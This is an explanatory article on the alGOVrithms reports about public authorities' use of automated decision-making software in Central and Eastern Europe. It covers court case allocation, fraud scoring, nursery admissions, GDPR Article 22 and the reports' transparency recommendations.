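# The alGOVrithms reports on automated decision-making in Central and Eastern European governments

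## How the 2019 study came about and how it was done

alGOVrithms is a series of three reports on how public authorities in Central and Eastern Europe use software to make decisions about citizens, or to help officials make them. Fundacja ePaństwo, a Polish organisation that campaigns for transparent government, published the first in May 2019. Further editions came out in March 2021 and March 2023, with some changes of country and partner. The first edition, *alGOVrithms* by Škop, Merényi and colleagues (2019), covers Czechia, Georgia, Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Slovakia. Its six authors are Michal Škop, Miklós Merényi, Teona Turashvili, Krzysztof Izdebski, Daniel Kerekeš and Vujo Ilić.

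### The organisations and the grant

ePaństwo (roughly "e-state") dates from 2010, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *ePaństwo Foundation* (2021), a directory entry that also lists three grants, $1.2 million in all, from the philanthropic organisation Luminate. The ePaństwo Foundation describes itself as a "civic tech" organisation, one that gives citizens, activists and officials practical tools for making government more open. One of these tools was a portal called Moje Państwo, "My Country", which brought a terabyte of data together in one place, as a member of staff explained in European Student Think Tank's *Interwiew with Asia Przybylska, communication coordinator at ePaństwo Foundation* (2016). The foundation later took the portal's name as its own. Izdebski still signed the March 2021 edition for ePaństwo. By 30 November 2021 the Moje Państwo Foundation was using its new name,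 in a post about a joint statement by 115 civil society organisations on the EU's planned AI law. The change therefore falls between those two dates.

Four partners did the research outside Poland. KohoVolit.eu, a Czech group that builds websites for comparing election candidates and following parliaments, covered Czechia and Slovakia. The Institute for Development of Freedom of Information (IDFI) covered Georgia, and the anti-corruption group K-Monitor covered Hungary. CRTA, a group of activists and journalists who monitor public institutions, covered Serbia. The work ran from November 2018 to April 2019, according to *alGOVrithms* (2019), CRTA's announcement of 21 May.

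The International Visegrad Fund supported the project with a grant titled "Are citizens governed by computer programs?" The governments of Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, four of the six that the project studied, finance the fund to promote cooperation in Central Europe.

ePaństwo had run into the subject before. In 2017 it and another Polish group, Watchdog Polska, asked the Ministry of Justice for the details of the Random Case Allocation System (SLPS), the software that has assigned cases to judges in Poland's common courts since January 2018. The ministry refused. In 2018 the foundation launched alGOVrithms to map such systems across the region, as noted by Tarkowski, in *Poland*, a chapter of a European survey by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch.

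### Automated decisions, algorithms and source code

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help an official make, a decision that a person would otherwise make alone. *Do you know what your algorithms are up to*, Izdebski's article about the 2019 findings, defines it in much the same way. The term covers both very simple and fairly elaborate systems.

A speed camera is one of the simplest forms of ADM, since it only compares a car's speed with the limit. In CANARD, Poland's national camera network, image-analysis software then reads the number plate and the system fines the driver. But in August 2018 the business daily *Puls Biznesu* revealed that CANARD was not fining drivers of electric cars. Gaps in the national vehicle register had led the software to put those cars in a special category exempt from speeding fines.

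The Polish labour ministry's system for profiling unemployed people, introduced in May 2014, was more complex. A labour-office employee asked each person 24 questions. The software used the answers to assess the person's "distance from the labour market" and readiness to enter or return to it, and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. The employee could change the profile before approving it, but according to official data that Tarkowski cites, employees did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Since they almost always accepted the software's result, there is good reason to count decision support as ADM, as well as fully automated decisions.

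An algorithm is the sequence of rules a system follows, and the source code is the program text that carries them out. In the labour-office system, the algorithm would state how many points each answer earned and which totals led to which profile. A jobseeker who had those rules could work out why she got her profile, but she would need the code to check whether the programmers had implemented them correctly. The distinction matters even more with a random draw. The rule may be as short as "pick a judge at random", while the code determines whether the draw is fair, through how it generates random numbers, whom it leaves out and how it handles exceptions. Poland's justice ministry explained in general terms how the SLPS worked but did not disclose the code.

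### What was already known

AlgorithmWatch published *Automating Society 2019* in January 2019, four months before alGOVrithms. It covers the EU institutions and 12 member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. For each country, the contributors described the public debate, proposals for regulation, the bodies responsible for oversight and the systems that public authorities and private companies were already running. AlgorithmWatch called it the first comprehensive study of ADM in Europe. An earlier study for the Council of Europe on algorithms and human rights examined the policy challenges that algorithms raise but did not inventory systems.

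The alGOVrithms team made a similar claim to be first, calling the report "probably the first document describing the broad perspective of this phenomenon" in the accompanying policy recommendations, which appear in IDFI's *alGOVrithms* (2019). The claim is wrong for ADM in Europe as a whole, since AlgorithmWatch had published earlier and covered twice as many countries. It is much more defensible for Central and Eastern Europe, because Poland is the only country in both studies. AlgorithmWatch did not cover Czechia, Hungary or Slovakia, and Georgia and Serbia were outside its scope because they are not in the EU.

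AlgorithmWatch's contributors also had less time, about five days each, and AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that this left no time for investigative research, freedom of information requests or following up when an office declined to answer. The alGOVrithms researchers had six months and made formal requests a central part of their work. Even for Poland, they could therefore add official answers on the record to questions that AlgorithmWatch's contributor had no time to ask.

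### What counts as an alGOVrithm

The team coined the word "alGOVrithm" for the part of ADM it wanted to study, namely automated processes that public authorities use in their decisions and that affect citizens' well-being. The exact 2019 wording is uncertain because the later editions both refer back to the first team but define the term differently. In *alGOVrithms 2.0*, Škop, Vincze and colleagues (2021) wrote of "automated selection or filtering processes" whose output influences well-being "directly or indirectly". In *alGOVrithms 3.0*, Škop, Vincze and colleagues (2023) dropped the words "selection or filtering", so the term could cover any type of automated process. They also applied "directly or indirectly" to how an authority uses the process, and required the influence on citizens to be direct.

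These differences affect whether some cases fit the definition. The 2023 edition includes the software behind the Czech weather service's warnings, which hardly selects or filters anybody and so would not fit the 2021 wording well. Software that picks which organisations an auditor will visit affects most citizens only indirectly, so a strict reading of the 2023 definition would exclude it. But the next sentence of the 2023 edition accepts a "direct or indirect (supportive) influence on citizens", which brings the two versions close together again.

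Neither wording mentions the technique inside the software, so speed cameras and random draws belong in the study alongside machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. AlgorithmWatch had argued for the same breadth a few months earlier, saying that "artificial intelligence" is a vague term and that simple rule-based systems, such as those that score people for risk, can have a major impact on their lives. A study restricted to AI would have missed most of the systems used in Poland. When the Polish government adopted a national AI policy in January 2021, Škop and colleagues pointed out that it applied only to AI, while most of the systems then in use ran on much simpler algorithms.

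Neither version sets a minimum effect on the citizen or defines what "well-being" includes, so much depends on each researcher's judgement of what is worth writing up.

### The method, step by step

The 2021 edition gives the fullest account of the method. In it, Škop and colleagues write that they started from the first edition's method and adjusted it at an online workshop in October 2020. The 2019 questionnaire has not been traced, so its questions may have differed in wording or number. They probably did not differ much in substance, because the 2021 questionnaire covers all the topics on which the 2019 abstract gives results: who owned the systems, who was responsible for their accuracy, whether anyone audited them and whether outsiders could see the code.

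Researchers first reviewed publicly available information. They often then interviewed experts and decision-makers, both to learn about the topic and to find out how much the officials knew about it. Next, they filed freedom of information requests, which a public body must either meet or refuse on a stated legal ground. Each researcher drafted a country report, and the editors compiled the drafts into a single report.

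It helps to hold interviews before sending requests, because a request works best when it names a system and asks for a particular document. Officials who did not know what ADM was had trouble with more general requests. In 2019, some offices replied only that their staff used computers and that some algorithms were therefore surely involved.

For each system the 2021 questionnaire had six headings:

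1. **What it does.** Do authorities use algorithms in their software, and in which sectors?
2. **How it works.** What is the content of the algorithm?
3. **How it is regulated.** Is there a law, or failing that an internal regulation or some other document?
4. **Who built it.** Did a public institution write the software or buy it from a company? If it bought it, on what legal grounds, and did the tender notice mention transparency?
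5. **Who can see it.** Is the code open to everyone, obtainable through a freedom of information request, or restricted to select groups?
6. **Who checks it.** Does anyone control its accuracy and fairness, and can a person or organisation appeal against the result?

The labour-office system is a useful test case for the later headings because its history is unusually well documented. The ministry's own IT department built it. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal decided that it needed a firmer basis in legislation. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns against surveillance, obtained the details of the questionnaire and the scoring algorithm in 2016 through a freedom of information request. Tarkowski reports that jobseekers could not get an explanation of the decision and that labour offices had little ability to evaluate the system. Freedom of information requests had therefore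 already worked for one system in Poland when the alGOVrithms team tried them on many systems in six countries at once.

### What the design can support

The study is strongest where a public body gave an answer. If a ministry confirms that it runs a system, or refuses to release the code and gives a reason, that is good evidence even if the rest of the study's design has flaws.

The number of systems listed under each country cannot be used to rank the countries, because it reflects access and effort as much as the real extent of automation. The researchers decided for themselves which institutions to approach and whom to interview, which Škop and colleagues justify by the different situations in each country. This is reasonable for a first look at an unfamiliar subject, but it means the study has no systematic sample. A researcher with a helpful contact at the tax office, for example, will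 find the software used there. KohoVolit.eu also had to cover two countries in the months that the other organisations spent on one. The results cannot be compared with an official total, since IDFI and its partners found no institution in any of the six countries that knew which systems were in use.

Negative findings need similar care. When the researchers write "we have not identified" a particular kind of law, audit or ethical code, they mean that they looked and did not find one. This is fairly convincing for national legislation, because it is public, but much less convincing for the internal rules of a municipal office that nobody may have contacted.

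The method also relies on authorities to describe their own systems. Poland's justice ministry, for instance, maintained that SLPS administrators could not interfere with the draw. Checking that claim would require the source code, or at least a large set of past allocations and someone able to analyse them. None of the six questions requires such a test, so the study can show that nobody outside the ministry could verify the draw, but not whether the draw was fair.

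ePaństwo, finally, was no neutral observer on this point. It was in dispute with the same ministry over the same software while it was coordinating the research. That is worth remembering when the authors characterise officials' attitudes, though it hardly affects the documentary evidence, because the ministry's refusal is a matter of record whoever made the request.

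## What the 2019 report found and recommended

The researchers found automated speed measurement in all six countries. Škop and his co-authors also list software that allocated judges and other officials, chose batches for inspection, distributed social benefits, looked for fraud and preselected bidders for public contracts. Only one of the institutions they studied used AI or machine learning. Almost everywhere else, people had written the rules, so an official or a contractor could have explained them.

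These findings appear in the report's abstract and in the policy recommendations that IDFI posted on 28 May 2019, both of which are short summaries. They cite a law or an official's answer for some of the countries, seldom describe how a system works, and give no count of systems.

### Software in the courts

Drawing judges at random is meant to stop a court president from steering a sensitive case to a friendly judge. Georgia, Serbia and Poland all had written rules for the draw. Škop and his co-authors cite Georgia's amended Organic Law on Common Courts, Serbia's 2009 Court Rules of Procedure, and a regulation that the Polish justice minister issued on 28 December 2017, days before the SLPS came into use. The Polish minister writes the rules for the software, and the minister's staff run it.

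Georgia left much of the detail of case distribution to its High Council of Justice. The council approved the procedure on 1 May 2017 and then amended it repeatedly, especially once the software was running, according to *The New System of Case Distribution in Common Courts*, a study by the Georgian human rights group EMC. As a general rule, a number generator picks the judge. Rustavi City Court began testing the system in July 2017, and all general courts had it from 31 December, according to an analysis by GDI, another Georgian organisation, of whether court presidents could still influence the distribution of cases. The system's weak point may be the cases that bypass the generator, since even a fair draw doesn't affect them. Amiranashvili (2025) counts "broad exceptions to automated case allocation" among the persistent problems of Georgia's digital courts.

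Izdebski writes that judges in these three countries could not themselves get information about how the system chose them. Poland's ministry refused to disclose the SLPS algorithm on the grounds that it was "technical information", and litigation followed.

Slovakia's Judiciary Council told the researcher that it did not have the source code of its own tool, which belonged to an outside company. A court order to hand over a document is little use against a body that never had it. The council also could not have checked the code for errors without the company's help.

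### Hungary's general law and Czech copyright

Hungary came closest to a general law on automated decisions. Its General Administrative Procedure Act of 2016 allows an authority to decide the simplest cases without human intervention. But the 2019 team called the rules general and "still not comprehensive", since they cover decisions on clients' requests, such as an application for a benefit. They do not obviously cover cases that the authority starts itself, such as picking a firm for inspection. In the 2021 edition, Škop and colleagues add that the automatic procedure was available for only a few types of case, while in a growing number of others software did everything except the last step. A law on fully automatic decisions does little to regulate these partly automated cases.

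In Czechia, public bodies generally did not release the code they used because they did not own the copyright. The method was public, however, when the law itself set out the procedure, regardless of who owned the software. For instance, the law specifies how the Interior Ministry checks a sample of the 50,000 signatures that presidential candidates must collect if they lack enough backing in parliament.

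Prague's speed cameras illustrate the copyright problem. The company that supplies the cameras also wrote the software and owns the code, so the city cannot change the system without the company. The contract did not mention algorithms. The cameras lead to about 300,000 fines a year, and a member of the municipal police reviews every one. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time employees, so a real review is feasible but probably quick. Officers can spot a photo that shows two cars or a tree hiding one, and courts have thrown out fines for such reasons, but a photo doesn't show whether the device measured the speed correctly. Prague relies on the technical verification required by Czech law to check the devices' accuracy.

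### STIR, the Polish system against tax fraud

STIR is a Polish system that uses banking data to detect tax fraud. Banks send information about business accounts to the national clearing house, whose software estimates the risk that someone is using an account for fraud. The head of the tax administration can then freeze the account for 72 hours, and in some circumstances for up to three months. A wrongly flagged business may not survive if it cannot pay its staff or suppliers for that long.

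The act that introduced STIR keeps its algorithm secret for security reasons, so ePaństwo could not argue, as it could with the SLPS, that the ministry had misread the freedom of information act. The remaining question was whether the legislature had provided a substitute for public scrutiny. The 2019 team found no external, independent audit of the system.

### Nurseries and kindergartens in Wrocław

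The report's abstract says officials in Wrocław use algorithms "to recruit children into nurseries", while Izdebski's article describes the software as a tool for recruiting kindergarten staff. The abstract is right about the children. In the City of Wrocław's *Regulamin rekrutacji elektronicznej do żłobków* (2018), the rules for electronic admission to nurseries, the candidates are children. In the city's *Logowanie do systemu elektronicznej rekrutacji* (2019), a login guide for kindergartens and schools, a new candidate is someone about to start there. The Polish word *rekrutacja* covers both admissions and hiring, which probably explains the error. Izdebski also says that parents compared results on social networks, which would be odd if the results concerned job applications.

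The nursery rules are public and quite precise. When a nursery has more candidates than places, the software adds up points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Family with three or more children | 750 |
| Child has a disability | 750 |
| Both parents work or study full-time | 370 |
| Only one parent works or studies full-time | 150 |
| Sibling at the same nursery, or applying at the same time | 100 |

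If two children have equal points, the older one gets the place. Presumably many families score exactly 370, so date of birth probably decides a good share of places. From September 2018, children also earned one point for each day they waited past their requested start date. A year's wait would add almost as many points as having two working parents, but the count restarted from zero if parents changed their preferred nursery.

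A parent can check a score against these rules, which is more than most people in the study could do. Izdebski's example concerns kindergartens, where the criteria may differ. Parents there complained of errors, unanswered letters and officials who could not answer questions, and publishing the criteria would not have solved these problems.

### What the six countries had in common

None of the six governments had an overall policy on automated decision-making. Poland's digital ministry had published a proposal for an AI strategy in November 2018, AlgorithmWatch reports, but neither the ministry nor the prime minister's office was working on automated decisions as such. In all six countries, the team found no ethical framework and no assessment of a system's likely effects on people.

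No single institution oversaw these systems. The Georgian researcher noted that each government body could develop whatever software it needed, and the same was true elsewhere. It was also unclear who was responsible for accuracy, since the state owned some tools and companies owned others. If a programming error gives a nursery place to the wrong child, the city may blame the supplier, and the supplier may blame the specification.

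When the researchers asked for code, authorities refused, citing security, copyright, economic secrecy or, in the Polish ministry's case, "technical information". Only one system, Serbia's software for assigning judges, had been through an outside audit, which the EU carried out because it had funded the software. A donor has some interest in its own project looking like a success, and the recommendations do not describe what the auditors tested.

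### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had applied for a year when the report came out. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if a contract requires the decision, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Article 22 might seem to remedy most of the problems above, at least in the four EU countries (Georgia and Serbia are outside the EU).

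The 2019 alGOVrithms report concluded that it would rarely help, because in most cases either a "human factor" was involved or the algorithm had no direct impact on the citizen. The report applied this reasoning even to speed cameras, because an officer in Prague reviews each case. This was a big generalisation from one city to all the countries, though the report hedged it with "it seems".

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union weakened the "human factor" argument in SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21). The case began when a lender in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the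 court reasoned, the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, while the agency would know but have no duty to explain it.

After SCHUFA, an official's signature at the end is not enough to keep a decision outside Article 22, because the test is how much the official relies on the software. Poland's profiling of the unemployed looks very vulnerable to challenge under this test, since staff almost never overrode the software. STIR is similar in that one body calculates a risk and another acts on it. However, Article 22 would protect only individuals, such as sole traders, and STIR's underlying act may count as national authorisation.

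At Wrocław's nurseries, a commission makes the final decision on admissions, but parents hand in their documents only after the software has selected their child. The commission therefore checks the selected children. The rules provide for no such check on the rejected children, so their applications may get no human review.

The SCHUFA judgment has limits. It concerned a prediction about a person's future behaviour, whereas a speed reading measures something that has already happened. Police work may also fall under a separate EU directive instead of the GDPR. The judgment hardly addresses the team's other reason, the lack of a direct impact. A random draw determines which judge hears a case but not who wins it, so a litigant would still have to show that the choice of judge affects her significantly.

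Where Article 22 does apply, a public authority will usually need a law that authorises the decision and protects the people concerned. In a 2025 article on Slovak administration, Jancat recommends such an explicit legal basis, with transparency, protection against discrimination, a public body responsible for each decision and human review. Assuming that a final signature makes such a law unnecessary is much riskier now than it was in 2019.

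### The recommendations

The 2019 alGOVrithms report first recommended a coordinating body within the government, because even prime ministers' offices did not know what software the bodies under them were using. The obvious first job for the coordinating body would be to compile a register of systems. This would be difficult, because officials who do not realise they are using an algorithm will not report it, and a definition broad enough to cover every system would also cover thousands of spreadsheets. A body inside the government would also find it awkward to challenge a powerful ministry. The report partly addresses this by also recommending mandatory audits by external, independent bodies.

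The 2019 report also recommends a "clear and possibly complex legal framework" that would settle who is responsible for a system and what rights citizens have. "Complex" probably means "comprehensive", the usual sense of the Polish *kompleksowy*. Such a law would be hard to write because it would have to suit systems as different as speed cameras, the random assignment of cases to judges and secret fraud scores. Legislation is also slow. In 2025, Sharp, Nespor and Klimentova were still asking how Czechia should word a provision on automated administrative decisions, although authorities were already using a number of tools.

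Ethical guidelines would be quicker to write than a law. They could cover choices that the law leaves open, for example by requiring a city to explain why a disability is worth about twice as many points as two working parents. But no one can enforce a guideline in court, and a government under pressure may well publish one to put off passing a law.

The report recommends involving civil society and outside experts throughout the creation of a system. This addresses a real weakness, since programmers and officials may not know how a rule will work for a particular group. The recommendation comes from civil society organisations themselves, which does not make it wrong, but their limited capacity is a practical obstacle. In the 2021 edition, Škop and colleagues concede that such groups had stayed silent on the subject, partly because they lacked money and technical expertise.

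Algorithmic Impact Assessments are the most concrete proposal. Izdebski compares them to the assessments that governments make before passing a law. The institution that wants the tool would have to show that it is necessary, describe its effect on citizens' rights, define the risks and say how it will evaluate the results. Wrocław could have used such an assessment to test in advance how many places would be decided by a child's birthday. The risk is that the institution assesses its own tool after it has already chosen a supplier. An assessment is much more useful if the institution publishes it before signing the contract and an outsider can send it back. ePaństwo later prepared a template with the Jagiellonian Club, a Polish association, so that public bodies could try the method.

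Slovakia and Prague lost control through their contracts. The team therefore recommended transparency clauses in contracts with software companies and open access to the source code. A public body has the most bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards it depends on the supplier for every change, and the supplier can charge what it likes. The clauses would therefore do little for systems already in use, at least until their contracts come up for renewal. Some suppliers might also charge more or decline to bid. The foundation later published guidelines for public buyers. In *AI and Automatic Decision Making in Public Procurement*, Siwanowicz-Suska presents them as a way to make AI purchases more effective and transparent.

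The team also asked authorities to publish guidelines explaining how their algorithms operate. Where explanations existed, the researchers found them very complicated, and they still left crucial questions unanswered. This problem is easy to fix, and clear guidelines would be more useful to most people than code. But guidelines can be wrong if programmers change the software and nobody updates them, and a citizen who sees only the guidelines cannot tell.

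Finally, there should be a system of review and remedy. To challenge a result, people need to know that software was involved, get reasons, and reach an official who can change the outcome. Even a successful appeal can come too late to be much help, for example when a family wins a nursery place in March but the parent had to go back to work in September.

An appeal also does nothing about officials who deliberately rig a system. Criminal sanctions could, and they make the most sense for this kind of manipulation, such as bypassing a draw to choose a judge. Prosecutors would need reliable records of who changed what, which is another reason for audits. Punishing honest mistakes would probably backfire, because it would encourage officials to hide faults in their software.

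### Should the code be public by default?

The most contested recommendation is open access to source code, because it conflicts with the authorities' reasons for refusing it, some of which are better than others.

Security is a serious objection to disclosing how fraud detection works. If STIR flags transfers above a certain amount, a fraudster who knows the amount will stay below it. The objection is much weaker for the random assignment of judges, because knowing that a computer picks at random does not help anyone predict the pick if the generator is sound. If the generator is flawed, secrecy makes the flaw harder for outsiders to find, and insiders can still exploit it.

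Copyright is a reason not to publish a company's source code without permission, but a poor reason to withhold the rules the code applies, because it does not cover the ideas and principles behind software. A Czech authority could therefore describe how its system makes decisions even if the supplier owns all the code. For new systems, it could buy the right to publish the code. "Technical information" is the weakest reason for withholding information because it does not identify any harm from disclosure.

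Publishing code has limits because few citizens can read it, and the published version may differ from the one the authority runs. Someone with access to the live system has to compare the two. Open Data Kosovo's *alGOVrithms 3.0. How automated are our public procedures*, a summary of the 2023 edition, suggests letting competent, independent auditors monitor such tools in Poland and Hungary, given the problems with the rule of law there.

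On balance, the team's default seems right for systems that allocate judges, places or benefits by fixed rules. The authority should always publish the rules, and should also publish the code unless it can name a specific harm from doing so. Keeping fraud-detection thresholds secret is reasonable only if an auditor outside the government can see them.

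## The 2021 and 2023 editions

Only Czechia, Hungary and Poland appear in all three editions. The 2021 edition added Kosovo and North Macedonia and dropped Georgia, Serbia and Slovakia, and the 2023 edition dropped North Macedonia. Open Data Kosovo coordinated the research for both later editions. Izdebski co-edited them and covered Poland in each, but he signed the 2023 edition for INPRIS, a Polish institute for law and society, instead of ePaństwo. Škop and colleagues released the 2023 edition in English, Albanian and Serbian. No fourth edition appears to have followed.

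Each edition has a table of the systems that the researchers identified:

| Country | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 2 | 3 |
| Hungary | 9 | 3 |
| Kosovo | 4 | 4 |
| North Macedonia | 4 | not covered |
| Poland | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **23** | **13** |

Apart from North Macedonia's departure, most of the drop from 23 to 13 comes from Hungary, and the 2023 table groups several Hungarian tools under broad labels such as "Fraud detection and selection". The drop therefore does not mean that governments were switching systems off. The 2021 total is also slightly too high because it includes a crowd-detection program that the press had reported in the Polish city of Gdynia. The city told the researchers that it did not use that program, though its Bosch cameras had built-in video analytics.

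### How governments got their software

In August 2020, Škop and colleagues announced that the 2021 edition would examine how the procurement of these tools could bring more transparency and control. Few of the systems they then found had been acquired through ordinary competition between suppliers.

The Polish town of Świdnik awarded a contract without a tender because it was the prize in a government innovation programme. The winner, RapidSoft, wrote software to find residents missing from the declarations on which households pay for rubbish collection. The software compares the declarations with records from the registry office, the social assistance centre, nurseries and schools. In 2019 it flagged over 1,300 people, and the town offered the software to its neighbours. Škop and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,300 really lived in Świdnik and owed money, so the figure does not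 measure the software's accuracy. Parents who enrolled a child in a nursery probably did not expect the town to use the enrolment form to check their payments for rubbish collection.

Asura Technologies, a company with experience in face recognition, proposed a Covid quarantine app to the Hungarian government, built it in about five weeks and licensed it to the state for free. The app prompted people in quarantine to take selfies at random times. Using it was voluntary, but those who agreed faced lower fines if they broke quarantine. Poland's app, by the start-up TakeTask and the digital ministry, was compulsory for people in quarantine, except for the visually impaired and anyone who declared that they had no suitable phone. Users had 20 minutes after a notification to take a selfie, while the app checked their location.

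A free licence saves money in an emergency, but it also removes the tender, where a government would normally set out its transparency requirements. But a tender does not guarantee competition or transparency. Hungary's treasury held an open tender for software that decides online applications for maternity benefit, and only the winners bid. The Hungarian tax authority told the researchers that its procurement documents were classified on national security grounds.

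### SMIL, the software of Kosovo's courts

The Kosovo Judicial Council began developing SMIL, a case-management system, in 2013. Among other tasks, it assigns new cases to judges. It narrows the choice to available judges in the right department, such as criminal law, and then picks one with equal probability. The council wants both random assignment and equal workloads. These aims can conflict, since equal odds may well give one judge three long trials in a month and a colleague three short ones.

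Public guidelines cover the use of SMIL as a whole, but the researchers found no rules specific to the allocation algorithm. One local and two foreign companies built the system, working alongside the council's staff at its offices. Foreign donors paid for and ran the procurement, so the contract was not on the national portal where such contracts usually appear. The code is closed to outsiders. The council's own IT division monitors the system. A presiding judge can reassign a case in exceptional circumstances and must give a reason, but does not look into why the software made its choice. The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning an allocation.

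By 2023 all of Kosovo's courts were using SMIL, and people could follow their own cases online. Škop and colleagues were now much more positive about its supervision. They wrote that, of the three countries whose court systems they described, only Kosovo had "systemic and independent control", because the Norwegian Judicial Administration monitored the project and received annual audit reports. This seems generous, since Norway's foreign ministry helps pay for SMIL and much of the description comes from the council. Škop and colleagues also don't report that any audit tested the draw itself. An auditor can establish that a project is on schedule and within budget without checking whether every eligible judge has the same chance of getting a case.

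### How court presidents got around ACCMIS

North Macedonia had used similar software, the Automated Court Case Management Information System (ACCMIS), in all 34 of its courts since 2010. It replaced the manual assignment of cases and was meant to prevent manipulation. Suspicion grew when cases against senior politicians and officials kept going to judges close to the ruling party, VMRO-DPMNE. After a change of government, the justice ministry inspected three of the country's most powerful courts, and its team concluded that court presidents had been assigning cases themselves.

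Prosecutors charged only Vladimir Panchevski, the former president of the Skopje Criminal Court. He was sentenced to three and a half years in prison and, according to the 2021 edition, was the only person in the country sentenced for abusing ACCMIS. Škop and colleagues put the number of cases at about 50, while the news site Meta.mk reported at least 40, most of them from the prosecution office for organised crime and corruption.

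That account is now out of date. An appeal court reduced Panchevski's sentence to two and a half years, and in February 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the verdict and sent the case back for retrial, according to MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022). He had served about two weeks. It is unclear whether the retrial has produced a new verdict. Panchevski had called the proceedings a politically motivated show trial, according to Republika's *Judge who defied the Zaev regime sentenced*, an article openly hostile to the government of the time. The criminal case therefore does not establish what he did, but the ministry's findings covered three courts and do not depend on his guilt.

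MIA reports that, according to the indictment, Panchevski told employees with access to ACCMIS to give particular cases to judges he had picked. The random draw may still have worked correctly in every case that went through it. Škop and colleagues write that court presidents could view the database but not change it. That restriction was of little use if a president could order a clerk with editing access to make changes.

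A second method keeps the draw but changes which judges are in it. It comes up in *Ribarev v. North Macedonia* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights case brought by Stojanche Ribarev, who succeeded Panchevski as acting president of Panchevski's court. The country's Judicial Council dismissed Ribarev as a judge after finding that in 2017 he had moved five criminal judges to the minor offences section, which did not need them. They received no new cases there. The council concluded that the only purpose was to keep them from getting cases brought by the Special Prosecutor, who was investigating the wiretapping scandal. Ribarev moved them back on 3 July, as soon as the prosecutor's deadline for indictments had passed.

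If a court has 20 criminal judges, moving five of them elsewhere raises each remaining judge's chance of being drawn from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 and reduces the chance for those five to zero. The software still draws fairly from its list, and a test of the code would find nothing wrong. Ribarev won in Strasbourg in November 2025 because he had been unable to appeal against his second dismissal, so the judgment does not clear him of the council's accusation. An earlier inquiry by council members had found no irregularities in the work schedule.

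Publishing the source code would not have exposed either method, which matters for the alGOVrithms recommendations. To detect either method, an outsider would have needed to check a log of every manual assignment, with the name of the person who made it, and a dated list of the judges in each draw. ACCMIS had been running for about seven years before the ministry's inspection.

The inspections continued, and in 2019 the justice minister said checks in seven courts had found that the software was distributing cases correctly. In December 2025 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted a draft resolution welcoming ACCMIS but remained concerned about how few people considered the country's judges independent.

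### Secret risk scores and narrow answers

Kosovo's tax administration has used software since 2015 to decide which businesses to inspect. Its staff built the system, and tax experts funded by USAID helped choose the first 20 to 30 parameters. By 2021 the software used more than 150 parameters and identified over 70% of the cases for inspection. That figure measures how much the administration relies on the software, not how often inspectors find fraud. Škop and colleagues found no law or audit procedure for measuring the software's accuracy. Another country in the Western Balkans has nevertheless adopted it as a successful practice.

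In Poland the researchers tried to learn about software used to detect fraud in applications for Covid aid. The Polish Development Fund, which paid the subsidies, had told the press that the software compared applicants' statements with tax and social insurance data and flagged, for example, amounts that were too high for the number of employees. ePaństwo asked the Central Anticorruption Bureau who had built the system, what it cost, who checked that it worked, how the authorities had chosen the contractor and what the terms of the contract were.

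The bureau refused to answer any of this, saying that the information was classified and that disclosure would hinder its operations and the prosecution of crime. That may justify keeping the thresholds secret, but it is hard to see how a fraudster could use the price or the method of choosing the contractor. ePaństwo challenged the refusal in the regional administrative court in Warsaw and was waiting for a hearing when the 2021 edition came out. The 2023 edition does not return to the complaint, and its outcome is unclear.

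Hungarian authorities more often avoided the subject by reading the questions narrowly. The media authority replied that it did not use automatic decision-making, although its IRIS system records broadcasts and pre-processes them to help find violations. IRIS held data on more than 8 million programmes from 141 channels. The police answered that their traffic-fine system was outside the scope of the research because people also took part in the decisions. Its 365 fixed and 160 mobile cameras send data to software that checks the vehicle register and opens a file. Nobody can intervene until the file exists, and an official checks the result afterwards. Car websites have reported fines for physically impossible offences, which most of the drivers simply paid.

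### Two methods that outsiders could examine

Disclosure worked better for an online career test that Hungary made compulsory for eighth-graders in 2020. News reports said the test steered pupils towards vocational training, in line with the government's industrial policy. The Education Office gave the researchers the table of parameters, and they concluded that the biases were hardly systematic and came mostly from the algorithm's simplicity. This is one of the few times in the series that researchers tested a suspicion against the actual rules, and the result largely favoured the government.

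The Czech check on presidential candidates' signatures performed worse. The interior ministry draws two samples of 8,500 signatures from each petition to estimate how many are valid. In 2013 it picked sheets at random and took every signature on them, instead of drawing individual signatures. Independent researchers concluded that the selection was not properly random and had most likely affected who could run. The ministry excluded three candidates, one of whom won her place back in court. The court accepted the sampling procedure as good enough.

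The problem is that signatures on the same sheet tend to be valid or invalid together, since one careless or dishonest collector can fill a whole sheet with invalid names. Suppose a sheet holds 20 signatures and the correlation between them is 0.3. By the standard formula for such samples, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 8,500 signatures are about as informative as 1,270 drawn one by one. A candidate close to the threshold could win or lose a place on the ballot by chance. This problem was visible without the source code because the ministry's procedure was known.

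### No surge in 2023, and no register either

Škop and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had found new systems but had "not seen a spike in the last two years". The evidence for this is thin, because researchers who depend on a government's answers cannot detect a spike if the government does not count its systems. When they sent requests in Poland, the justice ministry replied that it kept no records of automated tools in the courts or the prosecution service. The digital minister had no list of such programs in public bodies, "even in working form", and did not know whether anyone recorded the errors or rights violations they caused.

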